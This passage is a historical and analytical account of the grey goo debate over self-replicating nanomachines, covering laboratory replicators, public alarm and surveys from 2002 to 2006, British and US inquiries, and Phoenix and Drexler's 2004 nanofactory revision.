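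In *Stereodivergent synthesis with a programmable molecular machine*, Kassem, Lee, Leigh and colleagues (2017) came closer to Drexler's idea of a programmable arm. Their machine swings a molecule between two reactive sites. The product can form in four versions, which have the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. Two reactions happen in sequence, and the arm can be at either site for each, so there are four possible programs, each favouring a different version.

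These machines partly support Smalley's argument, because they work in a liquid and use catalysts to guide the reaction, as he said such machines must. But their catalysts are small synthetic molecules, so precise chemistry does not require enzymes.

In the 2017 work, the chemists controlled the machine themselves, adding acid or a base to swing the arm and then supplying the ingredients for the next step. The machine can make only a handful of small molecules. It cannot find its own ingredients or make any part of itself, whereas a replicator would have to make every component of its own arm.

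### DNA structures that copy themselves

Researchers have come closest to artificial replication with DNA, because its strands pair predictably and designers can choose which pieces will stick together. He, Sha, Zhuo and colleagues (2017), in *Exponential growth and selection in self-replicating materials from DNA origami rafts*, folded DNA into flat rafts and used a joined pair as a seed. Loose rafts in the liquid stick to the seed in matching positions. Ultraviolet light then bonds the attached rafts to each other, and warming the liquid separates the new pair from the old one. Both pairs can act as seeds in the next round.

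After 24 rounds the researchers had more than 7 million copies, where perfect doubling would have given nearly 17 million. This is the kind of exponential growth Drexler described in his bottle of chemicals. When the researchers made two competing kinds of raft, the acidity of the liquid decided which kind took over, so the rafts underwent a simple form of natural selection.

Zhou, Ni, Zhu and colleagues (2023) went further in *Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots*. Their device, about 100 nanometres across, grips separate DNA parts, folds them into position so that ultraviolet light can weld them, and releases the result. It can make copies of itself as well as other objects.

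These devices depend on their surroundings even more than von Neumann's machine did in its tank of spare parts. The experimenters supply the salt solution, the light, the changes of temperature, and finished rafts or strands, which are far more complicated than the simple chemicals in soil or sea water. Copying stops if the light goes off or the pieces run out. The rafts cannot turn a leaf into DNA, or make a strand of DNA from simple chemicals.

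### Has anyone shown that it is impossible?

Nobody has shown that assemblers are impossible. Smalley's 2001 argument would also rule out the ribosome, which exists, and laboratory reactions performed with a single needle have contradicted it. His later argument, that mechanical positioning will work reliably for only a few reactions, could still turn out to be right. The known successes are few, and each took years of specialist effort.

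Refuting the warning would also require showing that no set of reactions accurate enough for self-copying can run on ingredients found outdoors. There is a good case that running on such ingredients would be extremely hard for a dry, mechanical replicator, which would have to carry a clean chamber and purify all its raw materials. But bacteria do it in water, using membranes to keep out the wrong molecules. No general law therefore forbids it, and the claim of impossibility is false for water-based replicators.

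As of 2026, an artificial replicator that could survive in the wild looks very distant. No laboratory device comes close to feeding itself, and each one copies or builds only while people supply refined parts and energy. This is a strong reason not to fear an accident with today's equipment, but a weaker reason to accept Smalley's claim that assemblers will never be possible, which was a forecast about all future chemistry.

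## Public alarm and official inquiries, 2002 to 2006

By December 2003, when Smalley told Drexler that he had scared the children of Houston, they could have picked up the idea from many other sources. A thriller about runaway nanomachines had come out a year earlier, a campaign group had called for a halt to work with nanoparticles, and British newspapers had said that the heir to the throne feared grey goo. The British and US governments responded with inquiries. Many nanotechnologists thought the scenario was absurd but worried that everyone else believed it.

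### A novel, a campaign group and a prince

Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, published *Prey* in November 2002. In the novel, a company in the Nevada desert loses control of a cloud of microscopic machines that it built as a flying camera for the military. The machines reproduce, learn from experience and begin to hunt people. Unlike Drexler's goo, which is dangerous only because it multiplies, Crichton's swarm is dangerous because it evolves. Von Neumann gave his imaginary replicator this ability, and Drexler wanted designers to leave it out.

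*Prey* alarmed people who worked on nanotechnology, mostly because of how they thought other readers would react. Andrew Maynard, who in 2004 co-chaired the US government's working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology, later wrote that the book had sent the nanotech community "into a tizzy" over a public backlash that he called speculative. His account appears in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), a collection of reflections by people in the field.

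The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified seeds, demanded a moratorium. Hughes counts it among the watchdog groups that learned of these dangers from Joy's essay, and he says it wanted all nanotechnology research halted until scientists had investigated every safety issue. The wording in The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* is narrower and covers the use of synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories and in new commercial products. Hughes says that pollution by nanomaterials inspired the calls for a moratorium, and he treats self-replicating machines as a more speculative and distant threat.

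The group did write about runaway replication, but its version was "green goo", meaning living organisms that engineers had altered or built. Its proposed moratorium would have stopped the manufacture of particles that already existed, while the one Freitas proposed in 2000 would have stopped only machines that nobody could make.

In the spring of 2003 newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, wanted the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to investigate the "enormous environmental and social risks" of nanotechnology. A scientist who later helped to write the Royal Society's report recalled in *Physics World* that the prince's comments led to banner headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into grey goo. According to *Will grey goo take over the world?*, an article on the website of the Green Liberal Democrats, a British political group, the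 prince had merely asked questions. So few people knew anything about the subject that *Engines of Creation* seems to have been the main source of information.

The prince answered in July 2004 with an article in *The Independent on Sunday*. He wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe tiny robots would multiply and devour the planet. He did link nanotechnology with the possibility of a disaster like thalidomide, a drug that doctors around 1960 gave to pregnant women for morning sickness and that caused severe birth defects. That comparison fits a badly tested chemical much better than a replicator. He worried that companies might sell products before anyone understood their effects, but journalists had attributed the more dramatic fear of grey goo to him.

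The prince's denial had less influence than the headlines. Anthony Seaton, a specialist in lung disease at the University of Aberdeen, sat on the Royal Society's working group. Five years after its report, he still wrote in the Responsible Nano Forum collection that the prince had given a "royal seal of approval" to fears of grey goo.

### What people told the pollsters

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering ran the British inquiry together. In January 2004, less than a year after the stories about the prince, their pollsters interviewed a representative sample of 1,005 adults face to face. Only 29 percent were aware of nanotechnology, and about 19 percent could give some kind of definition, according to Semiconductor Digest (2004). Among those who could define it, 68 percent expected it to make life better and 4 percent expected it to make life worse.

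Researchers at North Carolina State University released a telephone survey of 1,536 American adults in July 2004. More than 80 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and most could not answer factual questions about it. Even so, 40 percent expected more benefits than risks. A Washington Times editorial (2004) reported that about 70 percent were somewhat or very hopeful and 80 percent were not worried.

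The researchers also asked people which of five risks it was most important to avoid. The results appear in Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004):

| Risk that respondents most wanted to avoid | Share |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles accumulating in the human body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
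| Uncontrollable spread of self-replicating nanobots | 12% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. If everyone in the sample answered, 12 percent is about 184 people, with a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points either way. Self-replicating machines therefore came last or close to it.

More than 12 percent may have feared nanobots, because each respondent could pick only one risk. Someone anxious about nanobots but slightly more anxious about surveillance would count only towards surveillance, and someone who chose the arms race may have been thinking of weapons that copy themselves. On the other hand, the interviewers had to describe the danger before anyone could choose it, and most of the people choosing knew almost nothing about the subject. Some of the 184 may never have thought about nanobots before the call. The finding that four in five people were not worried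 is better evidence that the country was calm.

The Foresight Institute took credit for the result. Its president, Christine Peterson, said that one of its central points had been that deliberate abuse mattered far more than accidents with nanobots, and that this message had come through "loud and clear". But more than four-fifths of the people surveyed had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so the message had probably not reached most of them. A simpler explanation is that they ranked the five risks by what already worried them. In 2004, with a war in Iraq and new surveillance powers in the news, many Americans would have ranked spying and weapons as the top risks of almost any technology.

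*Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005) reviewed 20 studies for a network of American science museums and found much the same elsewhere. Fewer than half of adults in the United States, Canada and Britain had heard of nanotechnology, and no more than a fifth could define it. In a 2005 survey, 42 percent of Americans called themselves very or somewhat familiar with it after hearing a definition, compared with 83 percent for stem cell research and 66 percent for genetically modified food. In one of the American studies, some people took "nano" for an acronym, a Spanish word or a name for a grandmother. Across the studies, adults expressed little fear, worry or anger.

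Flagg also reported that researchers had not yet found any effects of popular fiction. *Prey* may still have frightened some of its readers without shifting a national average. When a Chicago museum interviewed 41 groups of visitors in 2002, nanobots were among the applications they knew best, although only a tenth of the groups could explain correctly what nanotechnology was.

In 2005 Jane Macoubrie, one of the researchers behind the North Carolina survey, ran 12 focus groups in three American cities to find out what people worry about once they know more about nanotechnology. Participants were given a few pages of background to read. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005) reports that they welcomed the medical uses but were concerned about the lack of research into long-term effects on health and the environment. The reading may have steered them towards those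 effects. But if grey goo had taken hold of the public imagination, it should have come up prominently when participants were invited to discuss the risks. The Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows* reported that awareness had grown in a 2006 poll of 1,014 American adults, but that the majority had still heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

### The experts' fear of public fear

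Arie Rip, a Dutch sociologist of science, studied nanotechnologists' own beliefs in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). He used "folk theory" to mean a belief that circulates in a group because it seems plausible and helps people decide what to do, without anyone checking it carefully. One such belief was that the public was prone to "nanophobia". Rip thought the evidence for this was poor and that the phobia was mostly among experts, whose fear of the public's fear he called "nanophobia-phobia".

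Rip worked from what people in the field said and wrote, so he could not say what proportion of nanotechnologists held the belief, but other accounts support him. Maynard's remark about *Prey* describes this reaction, and Smalley's alarm over 30 school essays looks like another case of it. According to NISE Network's *Public Perception*, written for science museums, researchers and their backers in government, industry and venture capital were seriously concerned that fantasies of "self-replicating technology" might destroy support for rapid development.

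European consumers had rejected genetically modified food a few years earlier, to the surprise of the companies that sold it, and The New Atlantis reports that business leaders feared a repeat. The surveys show that no such backlash had happened by 2005, even after the novel, the moratorium campaign and the royal headlines, and that the public was not yet frightened of grey goo. The business leaders' fear could still have been reasonable, because people who have never heard of a technology have no settled opinion of it, and one bad story might turn them against it.

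The mistake may have affected how officials and scientists dealt with the warning. Somebody who believes the public is close to panic will want to reassure people quickly, and "it is impossible" is more reassuring than "it is difficult, far off and worth watching". Many scientists at the time preferred to say it was impossible.

### The British inquiry

In June 2003, about two months after the stories about the prince, the British government commissioned the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The working group included a philosopher, a social scientist and people from campaigning and consumer organisations as well as scientists and engineers. The physicist Richard Jones, writing in the Responsible Nano Forum collection, thought this mix showed a new openness. He also praised the group for accepting that public debate should happen early, before a technology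 has had major effects and people have taken sides.

Grey goo came up at a workshop in autumn 2003. The Royal Society's summary, *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed*, issued that November, records that many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were "likely to be physically impossible". Britain's Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, had written earlier that year in *Our Final Century* that machines able to eat the whole biosphere would not breach any known physical law. Rees had the stronger argument, since bacteria are a counterexample to the participants' view, as they are to Smalley's. But a machine can be consistent with the laws of physics and still be centuries away or never worth building.

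The final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, came out on 29 July 2004 and was more careful than the workshop had been. It found no evidence for self-replicating nanomachines in peer-reviewed research and no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or in industry, and it concluded that the possibility lay too far in the future to concern regulators. This judgement about timing leaves open whether such machines are possible, and it rules out deliberate misuse only for as long as nobody knows how to build one. The report also asked the government to watch for new developments and to have outside experts review progress after a few years, which would have given the government a chance to notice if the prospects changed.

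Seaton recalled that the physicists on the working group could deal with grey goo "from first principles". Nanoparticles, which are less than about 100 nanometres across, were much harder. Companies were already putting them in sunscreens, cosmetics and other products, but nobody understood well how they interact with human cells, so the group could not calculate the danger. Instead, it reasoned by analogy with materials that had already hurt people. It compared roughly spherical particles to air pollution, which damages the lungs and heart, and carbon nanotubes (long, thin cylinders of carbon atoms) to asbestos.

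The nanoparticle warning was also about a harm that nobody had observed, but it was easier to investigate than the warning about grey goo. Doctors had decades of measurements on the materials to which nanoparticles were compared, so they knew which organs to examine and roughly what doses to worry about. Researchers could also obtain nanotubes and test them, which they could not do with replicators. By 2009, according to Seaton, a team in Edinburgh had answered one of the most urgent questions, whether some nanotubes behave like asbestos.

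The working group made 21 recommendations, and most of them concerned particles. Among other things, it wanted:

- regulators to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new substances, even when the same chemical was already on sale in larger pieces
- manufacturers to publish their safety tests and label products that contained nanoparticles
- independent scientific advisers to assess those products before companies could sell them
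- factories and laboratories to avoid releasing particles as far as possible, and a ban on using free nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater until more was known
- a new research centre to study the effects on health and the environment

Seaton thought that the word "asbestos" had a large effect. People tend to suspect that a panel of eminent scientists will side with the establishment, and a panel that compares a promising new material to asbestos is clearly not doing that. He wrote that the comparison also alerted the scientists and technologists who produced and used nanotubes to a possible risk, and allowed regulators to issue advice on reducing it.

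### What Congress asked for

President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. It authorised $3.7 billion for research over four years and required the study of molecular self-assembly that led the National Research Council to assess Drexler's machines.

In another clause, Congress asked the council to assess the need for "standards, guidelines, or strategies" for the responsible development of nanotechnology. The list of subjects began with self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into natural environments. It also included encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence.

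Most of these items could have come from the later chapters of *Engines of Creation*, so by 2003 Drexler's warning was part of an American statute. But the clause called for a study and prohibited nothing. It also set no deadline for acting on the findings, which appeared in the council's 2006 review.

Congress asked how to control machines whose development it was not funding. The New Atlantis noted in 2007 that no federal research money had gone to advanced nanotechnology of Drexler's kind, while the government was spending about $1.4 billion a year on the broader field. The act required that some of the research budget go to centres that would study "societal, ethical, and environmental concerns", and universities in California and Arizona soon had large programmes. The New Atlantis was sceptical of these programmes and remarked that no field had ever faced "such intense scrutiny so prematurely".

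### Did grey goo draw attention away from nanoparticles?

Writers for the NISE Network described nanophobia as "a kind of smoke screen" over more sober concerns about health, privacy, the environment and the movement of capital and jobs. Drexler also complained, in his 2004 article *You have been 'grey gooed'*, that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues, including research paths and strategic competition. Both complaints rest on the natural but hard-to-prove assumption that attention would otherwise have gone to the subjects the writers thought important.

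Newspaper coverage gives the complaint some support. When the prince asked about environmental and social risks, newspapers ran headlines about robots eating the planet. Those stories told readers less about his concerns than a plain report would have. A journalist with space for only one nanotechnology story had a strong incentive to write about grey goo.

The record of safety research does not fit the complaint well. If grey goo had been holding that research back, there should have been less of it at the height of the alarm and more after the academies set the scenario aside. But the research was already missing before the alarm peaked. In 2002 Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, described how her team had searched a field with more than 12,000 citations a year and found no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials. At the time, grey goo drew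 little attention beyond a small circle of enthusiasts and readers of *Wired*. Over the next few years, when the novel and the headlines appeared, scientists published dozens of such studies. In a widely reported one, buckyballs, the round carbon molecules that Smalley had helped to discover, seemed to cause brain damage in fish.

After July 2004, British officials no longer had reason to think about grey goo, but money for research into nanotechnology's hazards remained scarce. Seaton wrote that the government welcomed the academies' report and then set aside almost no new money for this research. Jones regretted that ministers had passed up a relatively small, focused investment. In late 2006 the academies declared themselves "seriously concerned at the lack of progress", and by 2009 Britain still had no dedicated research centre of the kind the working group had asked for. In the United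 States, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, said in September 2006 that the government was on the right path but was "sauntering down it".

The people closest to the problem explained the delay without mentioning grey goo. Seaton, who had been less enthusiastic than his colleagues about asking for large sums, said that a committee on any subject will call for more research on it. He thought the theoretical risk from nanoparticles was small compared with the other problems a medical funder had to consider, such as pandemics, an ageing population, and alcohol. David Santillo of Greenpeace blamed commercial secrecy, which kept safety data from the public. He also described an argument among European officials and companies over whether nanotubes were legally the same as graphite, in which case manufacturers would not have to register them separately.

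Jones thought attention had shifted the other way. Because work on toxicity started late, he wrote, that issue had dominated the public discussion and crowded out the far-reaching consequences that nanotechnology might have in the longer term. He took part in the British debate throughout, so he was well placed to judge, but he too was describing an impression rather than counting articles. Psychologists have since run experiments on whether distant risks distract people from present ones, but these cannot show what a funding official in 2004 would have done if he had never heard of grey goo.

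### Did grey goo bring about the inquiry?

Seaton asked readers to imagine what would have happened without the academies' report. He described a country in which the prince had endorsed the fear of grey goo, environmental groups were raising various other hazards, and both sides were preparing for a fight like the one over genetically modified crops. He thought the report calmed the situation, and the technology went ahead. On this account, the scare helped to produce an inquiry that spent most of its effort on the real danger.

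The grey goo headlines plausibly helped prompt the inquiry, since the government commissioned it about two months later. A minister facing questions about grey goo would find it convenient to refer the matter to the Royal Society, which the prince had already named. But Seaton's description includes two other causes. Campaigners were already demanding a moratorium on nanoparticles, and the quarrel over genetically modified food had taught British officials what could happen if they waited. Maynard's account adds a third, that toxicologists were beginning to find hints that nanoscale materials could affect the body in unusual ways. Given these other causes, the government might well have ordered a similar inquiry within a year or two even if nobody had mentioned replicators. Grey goo probably accounts for some of the haste and much of the publicity.

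Three people who had been close to the subject assessed what the inquiry achieved for safety. Jones credited it with shaping much of the debate over the following five years. Seaton, who was assessing his own work, said that it helped persuade the European Union to fund several research programmes, and that he and other specialists in asbestos and air pollution formed a research group without special funding to pursue its questions. Maynard could not imagine that there would have been as much activity without the inquiry, but he thought that people had treated its report as a landmark and then neglected to read it.

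The inquiry had much less influence on American safety work. Colvin had warned about the lack of toxicology research in 2002, and Maynard was already leading nanotechnology research at the federal institute for occupational safety when the British report appeared. Both could see, without any story about replicators, that workers were breathing in particles whose effects nobody had measured.

Binding rules came slowly and concerned particles. According to The New Atlantis, the first regulation in the United States aimed specifically at nanomaterials was an ordinance that Berkeley, California, passed in late 2006. It required companies that used or researched nanomaterials in the city to disclose the nature of their work. Around the same time, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it could regulate a Samsung washing machine as a pesticide because Samsung claimed that the silver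 ions the machine released killed bacteria. Samsung could have avoided the rule by dropping the claim from its advertisements, without changing the machine. In November 2009, the European Union adopted a requirement that cosmetics companies label nanomaterials, more than five years after the British working group had recommended labels.

Some of the group's advice had no effect. The group had wanted governments to prohibit the release of loose nanoparticles to clean up soil and groundwater, but by 2009 people were doing this at 45 sites around the world.

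The effort to understand and prevent the hazards of nanotechnology before it had done any harm was unusual. Seaton believed it was the first such effort for any new technology, but in 1975 biologists had met at Asilomar in California and agreed on limits for recombinant DNA experiments, which had hurt no one. In 2009 Seaton and Maynard both wrote that, as far as they knew, engineered nanomaterials had not harmed anybody. The precautions may have contributed to that, or the particles in use may not have been very dangerous. It was also early to tell, since the diseases that asbestos causes usually take decades to appear.

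## The 2004 revision by Drexler and Phoenix

On 9 June 2004, seven weeks before the Royal Society's working group reported, the journal *Nanotechnology* published a four-page article by Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler called "Safe exponential manufacturing". The journal labelled it as opinion. Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, the group that had taken Drexler's side against Smalley.

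In exponential manufacturing, factories make more factories, so capacity keeps doubling. In *Engines of Creation*, the doubling came from cell-sized machines that copied themselves. Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers could achieve this doubling without such machines and would have little reason to build them.

### A factory that its owner can copy

Drexler and Phoenix proposed a desktop nanofactory. Tiny machines fixed inside it would join molecules into small blocks, larger machines would join those into bigger blocks, and so on up to a finished product. The Foresight Institute's press release *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) compares the machines to the conveyor belts and robots of an ordinary factory. A machine removed from the nanofactory would be as inert as "a light bulb pulled from its socket".

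The owner would supply purified chemicals, electricity and a file of instructions. With the right file, the factory could make the parts of another factory. Phoenix and Drexler called such a system "autoproductive", meaning that people can use it to make a duplicate of itself, but only with substantial outside help. Similarly, a machinist in a good machine shop can use its lathes to make another lathe, but the shop cannot copy itself on its own.

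Unlike von Neumann's machine, which carried its own description on a tape, a nanofactory can have its description stored on someone else's computer. A person has to send the file, order more chemicals and plug in the new factory.

The distinction is less clear than the new word suggests. After the article appeared, the Foresight Institute issued revised safety guidelines that defined a replicator as a device containing both the machinery to build others like itself and the instructions for doing so. By that definition, a nanofactory would become a replicator if its owner left the factory's own blueprint in its memory. It would still depend on delivered chemicals, and that dependence is the main reason a nanofactory is safe. Leaving out the blueprint is an extra precaution.

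Factories of this kind could still multiply very quickly. Drexler explained the arithmetic in a conversation summarised in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (a newer name for molecular manufacturing), published by the American charity evaluator GiveWell in June 2015. If molecules sit a nanometre apart on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second, 100 million of them pass a given point every second. Drexler divided that by a hundred to be cautious, which left a million operations a second. At that rate, a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. His 1986 replicator had the same speed and copying time.

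Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, allowed up to 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, for a production system to double. At that rate, one factory would become about 131,000 in two days. If each could also make a kilogram of goods every 10,000 seconds, together they would make about 130 tonnes every 10,000 seconds. This would take at least 130 tonnes of purified chemicals each time, so growth would stop if deliveries stopped. Phoenix and Drexler kept the doubling that made the 1986 warning frightening, but moved it into factories, where people would have to buy the materials for each doubling.

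### Why a good factory would make a poor replicator

Phoenix and Drexler wrote that manufacturing systems do not need to be able to move about, use natural resources or "undergo incremental mutation". A manufacturer would have an engineering reason to leave out each of these abilities.

A factory gains nothing by moving. In an article for the *Times Higher Education Supplement* nine days later, Drexler described a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, as mobile as a desktop printer. The machine would need the fan to remove waste heat. He had estimated that wasteful methods would give off 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram. At that rate, a factory making a kilogram every 10,000 seconds would give off 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles.

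The small machines in a factory also don't need descriptions of themselves. Each replicator in Drexler's 1986 design had its own tape and computer, and the computer accounted for most of its atoms. In a factory, one computer can direct many arms, so most of the 1986 machine is unnecessary.

The chemistry matters most. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the factory that Drexler designed in 1992 would take in a solution of small organic molecules, sort them, and orient each one. Ten stages of progressively larger machines would then assemble an object of about a kilogram in about an hour. Because the designers choose the ingredients, each device can specialise in one reaction. A replicator in a wood would have to extract usable pieces from bark, soil, insects and rainwater. In its summary of the article, University of Toronto Magazine highlighted the point that natural chemicals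 are too varied for runaway replication to be practical.

Evolution requires small inherited changes. A factory that receives its instructions from a master file does not pass on copying errors, because the next factory is built from the same file. Changing one gene usually alters a living thing only slightly, but designers can also encrypt the file so that a single wrong digit scrambles all of it and leaves the machine without a usable blueprint.

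Phoenix later told GiveWell that a builder of grey goo would need, among other things, a nanofactory small enough to move around, an equally small processor for raw materials, a system for harvesting them, and an efficient computer for every machine. The whole thing would also have to be too small to clean up easily. He thought each of these would be a challenging advance and that the result would serve no practical purpose.

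This is a good argument against grey goo starting with a factory accident. A fault can stop a machine from working, but it can't add the parts the machine would need to move around. In 1986 Drexler had relied on engineers remembering to leave out dangerous abilities, but by 2004 he could say that adding them would take great effort. The argument assumes that nanofactories would work roughly as he described, and nobody has built one.

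### Accidents the argument does not cover

The efficiency argument applies to machines for making goods, but not to machines that have to work outdoors. Neil Jacobstein, who led the drafting of the Foresight Institute's guidelines, saw uses for replicating systems in medicine, environmental monitoring and security (Jacobstein 2006, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*). He expected responsible organisations to control them so thoroughly that they could be "arbitrarily safe". But a device that monitors a forest has to survive there, and its designers might well be tempted to let it draw energy from its surroundings. People who wanted products like the spaceship seeds in *Engines of Creation* would have an incentive to solve the problem that a nanofactory avoids.

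An accident can also begin with a deliberate act. Somebody might build a replicator as a weapon, or to test defences against one, and then lose control of it. In 1979 anthrax spores that the Soviet Union had deliberately produced escaped by accident from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised this difficulty in his 2002 paper "Existential Risks". He thought engineers could in principle make a fatal nanotechnology accident extremely improbable, but he compared the technology to nuclear power, which people could have used only for reactors. They also built large arsenals, which created the danger of an accidental war.

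Even if a nanofactory cannot replicate out of control, it could make something that can. Phoenix and Drexler acknowledged that advanced nanotechnologies could be used to build dangerous replicators, "with great difficulty and little incentive". How much easier a nanofactory would make building one is unknown, and in 2015 GiveWell listed this among the questions on which it was highly uncertain.

### The claims of 1986 and 2004

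| Question | Drexler in 1986 | Phoenix and Drexler in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Is grey goo physically possible? | Yes. Designed replicators could outcompete living things. | Yes. No law of nature forbids it. |
| Could it happen by accident? | In principle, if a single replicator of the wrong kind escaped. Simple replicators would be easy to contain. | Not from a nanofactory, which would lack the necessary parts. |
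| Could somebody do it on purpose? | Yes, and a speck of replicators could be more potent than nuclear weapons. | Yes, with great difficulty. |
| Is it likely? | He gave no probability. The danger depended on whether people prepared. | They gave no probability, but saw little incentive to build it. |
| What is the most serious danger? | Governments and other hostile groups with replicators and advanced AI. | An arms race in weapons that do not copy themselves. |

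Drexler dropped the assumption that molecular manufacturing would depend on free-floating replicators, along with the laboratory accident scenario that relied on it. He still claimed that grey goo was physically possible and that somebody could make it deliberately.

The position in the last row of the table changed less than the publicity suggested. In 1986 Drexler already feared governments more than accidents, but he expected them to use replicators as weapons. By 2004 he and Phoenix thought that weapons that did not copy themselves would be easier to build and more likely to attract money.

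That judgement about armies is plausible, because a general wants a weapon that he can stop and that won't destroy his own country. As examples of what a military might build, Phoenix gave GiveWell mosquito-like machines that deliver a poison and objects that alter the local climate by concentrating sunlight. GiveWell's staff added drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A state that could double its arsenal every few hours might be tempted to strike before its rival could do the same. Phoenix also doubted that the logic of nuclear deterrence would hold when both attacks and defences kept changing.

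However, the ranking depends on how people weigh likelihood against severity. A war fought with mass-produced drones is easier to imagine than grey goo, but it would probably leave survivors. Someone who cares most about human extinction could accept everything Phoenix and Drexler wrote about incentives and still rank grey goo higher than they did.

Drexler and Phoenix asked governments to prohibit building anything that resembles a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. If they were right about efficiency, the ban would cost manufacturers nothing, which makes it much easier to agree on than Joy's relinquishment. But it would be least effective against the people it is aimed at. Merkle's objection to leaky bans, which the Foresight Institute's guidelines repeat, applies at least as strongly here, because once accidents are set aside, the only people left to worry about are those who would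 break the rule.

### "Slays grey goo myths"

The Institute of Physics, which publishes the journal, announced the article with the headline "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". This was misleading, because the article said that somebody could build a runaway replicator deliberately and called for a ban. The Foresight Institute used a milder headline, in which Drexler "calms fears", but its release mentioned those two points only in the abstract printed below the main text. The release also described the fear as "scientifically addressed", which is generous for a short opinion piece.

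Drexler complained about the coverage, citing the *Sydney Morning Herald*. It had reported that the scientist who first raised the alarm now thought there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology". Two sentences later it reported a far more serious danger, powerful weapons that do not replicate. Drexler remarked that people had called him both a proponent and an opponent of nanotechnology, and that here both descriptions appeared in the same paragraph. That autumn the University of Toronto's magazine wrote that he had "consigned" the scenario to myth, which resembles the Institute of Physics headline more than the article.

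The ETC Group, a critic of Drexler, gave one of the more careful accounts of the article. Its *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) claimed, under the heading "Red Herrings: Goo Be Gone?", that Drexler had reversed his position, but explained that he still considered mechanical self-replication possible and had only stopped considering it necessary. The group had an interest in setting the subject aside because it was trying to direct attention to nanoparticles and engineered organisms.

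The most consequential misreading of the new article appeared in an official report. On 29 July, the Royal Society's working group assigned fears of grey goo to "the realm of science fiction" and cited the article as evidence that Drexler "has since retracted his position". An annex explained that most scientists believed the mechanical self-replicating nanorobot to be impossible. The article did not support that belief. Drexler still thought such a machine could exist, and agreed with those scientists only that people should stop worrying about it. A civil servant who read only those pages of the report would have concluded that he now agreed with the scientists who had always dismissed his warning.

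Drexler's wording made the misreading easier. In the *Times Higher Education Supplement* he called grey goo "an obsolete distraction", and he mentioned only later in the article that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. He blamed the scare for setting back research and for provoking "false scientific denials" by people who wanted to protect their own, unrelated kinds of nanotechnology.

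Drexler was asked what he would do differently if he could go back 20 years. He said he would still have described the risks, because it would have been irresponsible to present only the benefits. In 1986 he had feared that people would be so taken with cures for cancer and an end to fossil fuels that they would ignore the dangers. But he would have chosen a less catchy name, and he suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less notice. That name would also have changed the warning, because it leaves out accidents, and in 1986 he had written that people could not risk certain accidents.

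His other regret is more convincing. He wished he had started earlier to describe molecular manufacturing as a desktop factory instead of a process modelled on biology. The image of a machine like a printer would have kept readers from imagining a swarm.

### Had the designs changed, or the politics?

Drexler explained the revision by saying that researchers had begun discarding small self-replicating systems more than a decade before 2004, and the published designs support this. His first scientific paper on the subject, in 1981, and *Engines of Creation* both took living cells as their model. His 1992 book replaced the cell with a factory. Merkle published a simpler version in 1997, and Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, worked through the power supply, the effects of radiation damage and the joints between parts. He concluded that such a factory should be able to duplicate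 itself. Drexler had also told Smalley in December 2003 that his nanofactories would contain no roaming nanobots. He therefore did not invent the idea that factories could replace replicators in 2004 to quieten the newspapers.

A plain public statement that grey goo had become irrelevant to manufacturing did not come until twelve years after *Nanosystems*. By then Drexler had reason to want the subject closed, after Crichton's novel, the headlines about the prince, Smalley's accusation about frightened children and a federal law that left Drexler's kind of research without money.

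Some people close to the Foresight Institute had been suspicious earlier. In a message of May 2000, Hal Finney raised mostly technical objections to Freitas's calculation, but he ended by writing that the institute "seems to have made a political decision to downplay gray goo" over the previous several years, and that Freitas's paper unfortunately fitted that position. He also thought the jargon in its title was there for political effect. He offered no document or inside account, so the charge is an informed reader's impression.

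Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the accusation in full and endorsed it, and his endorsement carried more weight because he signed his reply as a senior associate of the institute. That title does not show that he took part in any decision, but his advice against announcing a moratorium was just the kind Finney suspected. He asked why anyone should "call attention to ourselves now" and recommended quoting the institute's guidelines "in a heavy, serious tone of voice". This was advice on managing public opinion, and it did not depend on whether the danger was real. Yudkowsky thought the danger was real and that Freitas had understated it.

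The same message contains evidence for Drexler's side. Yudkowsky expected the first military nanotechnology to be very strong jet fighters, followed by mass-produced nuclear weapons, and he thought people would have to survive those before anybody could threaten the biosphere. Four years later Phoenix and Drexler ranked the dangers in much the same order. Yudkowsky believed that grey goo was being played down and had reached his ranking without any need to calm the public, so Phoenix and Drexler's ranking was probably a sincere technical view.

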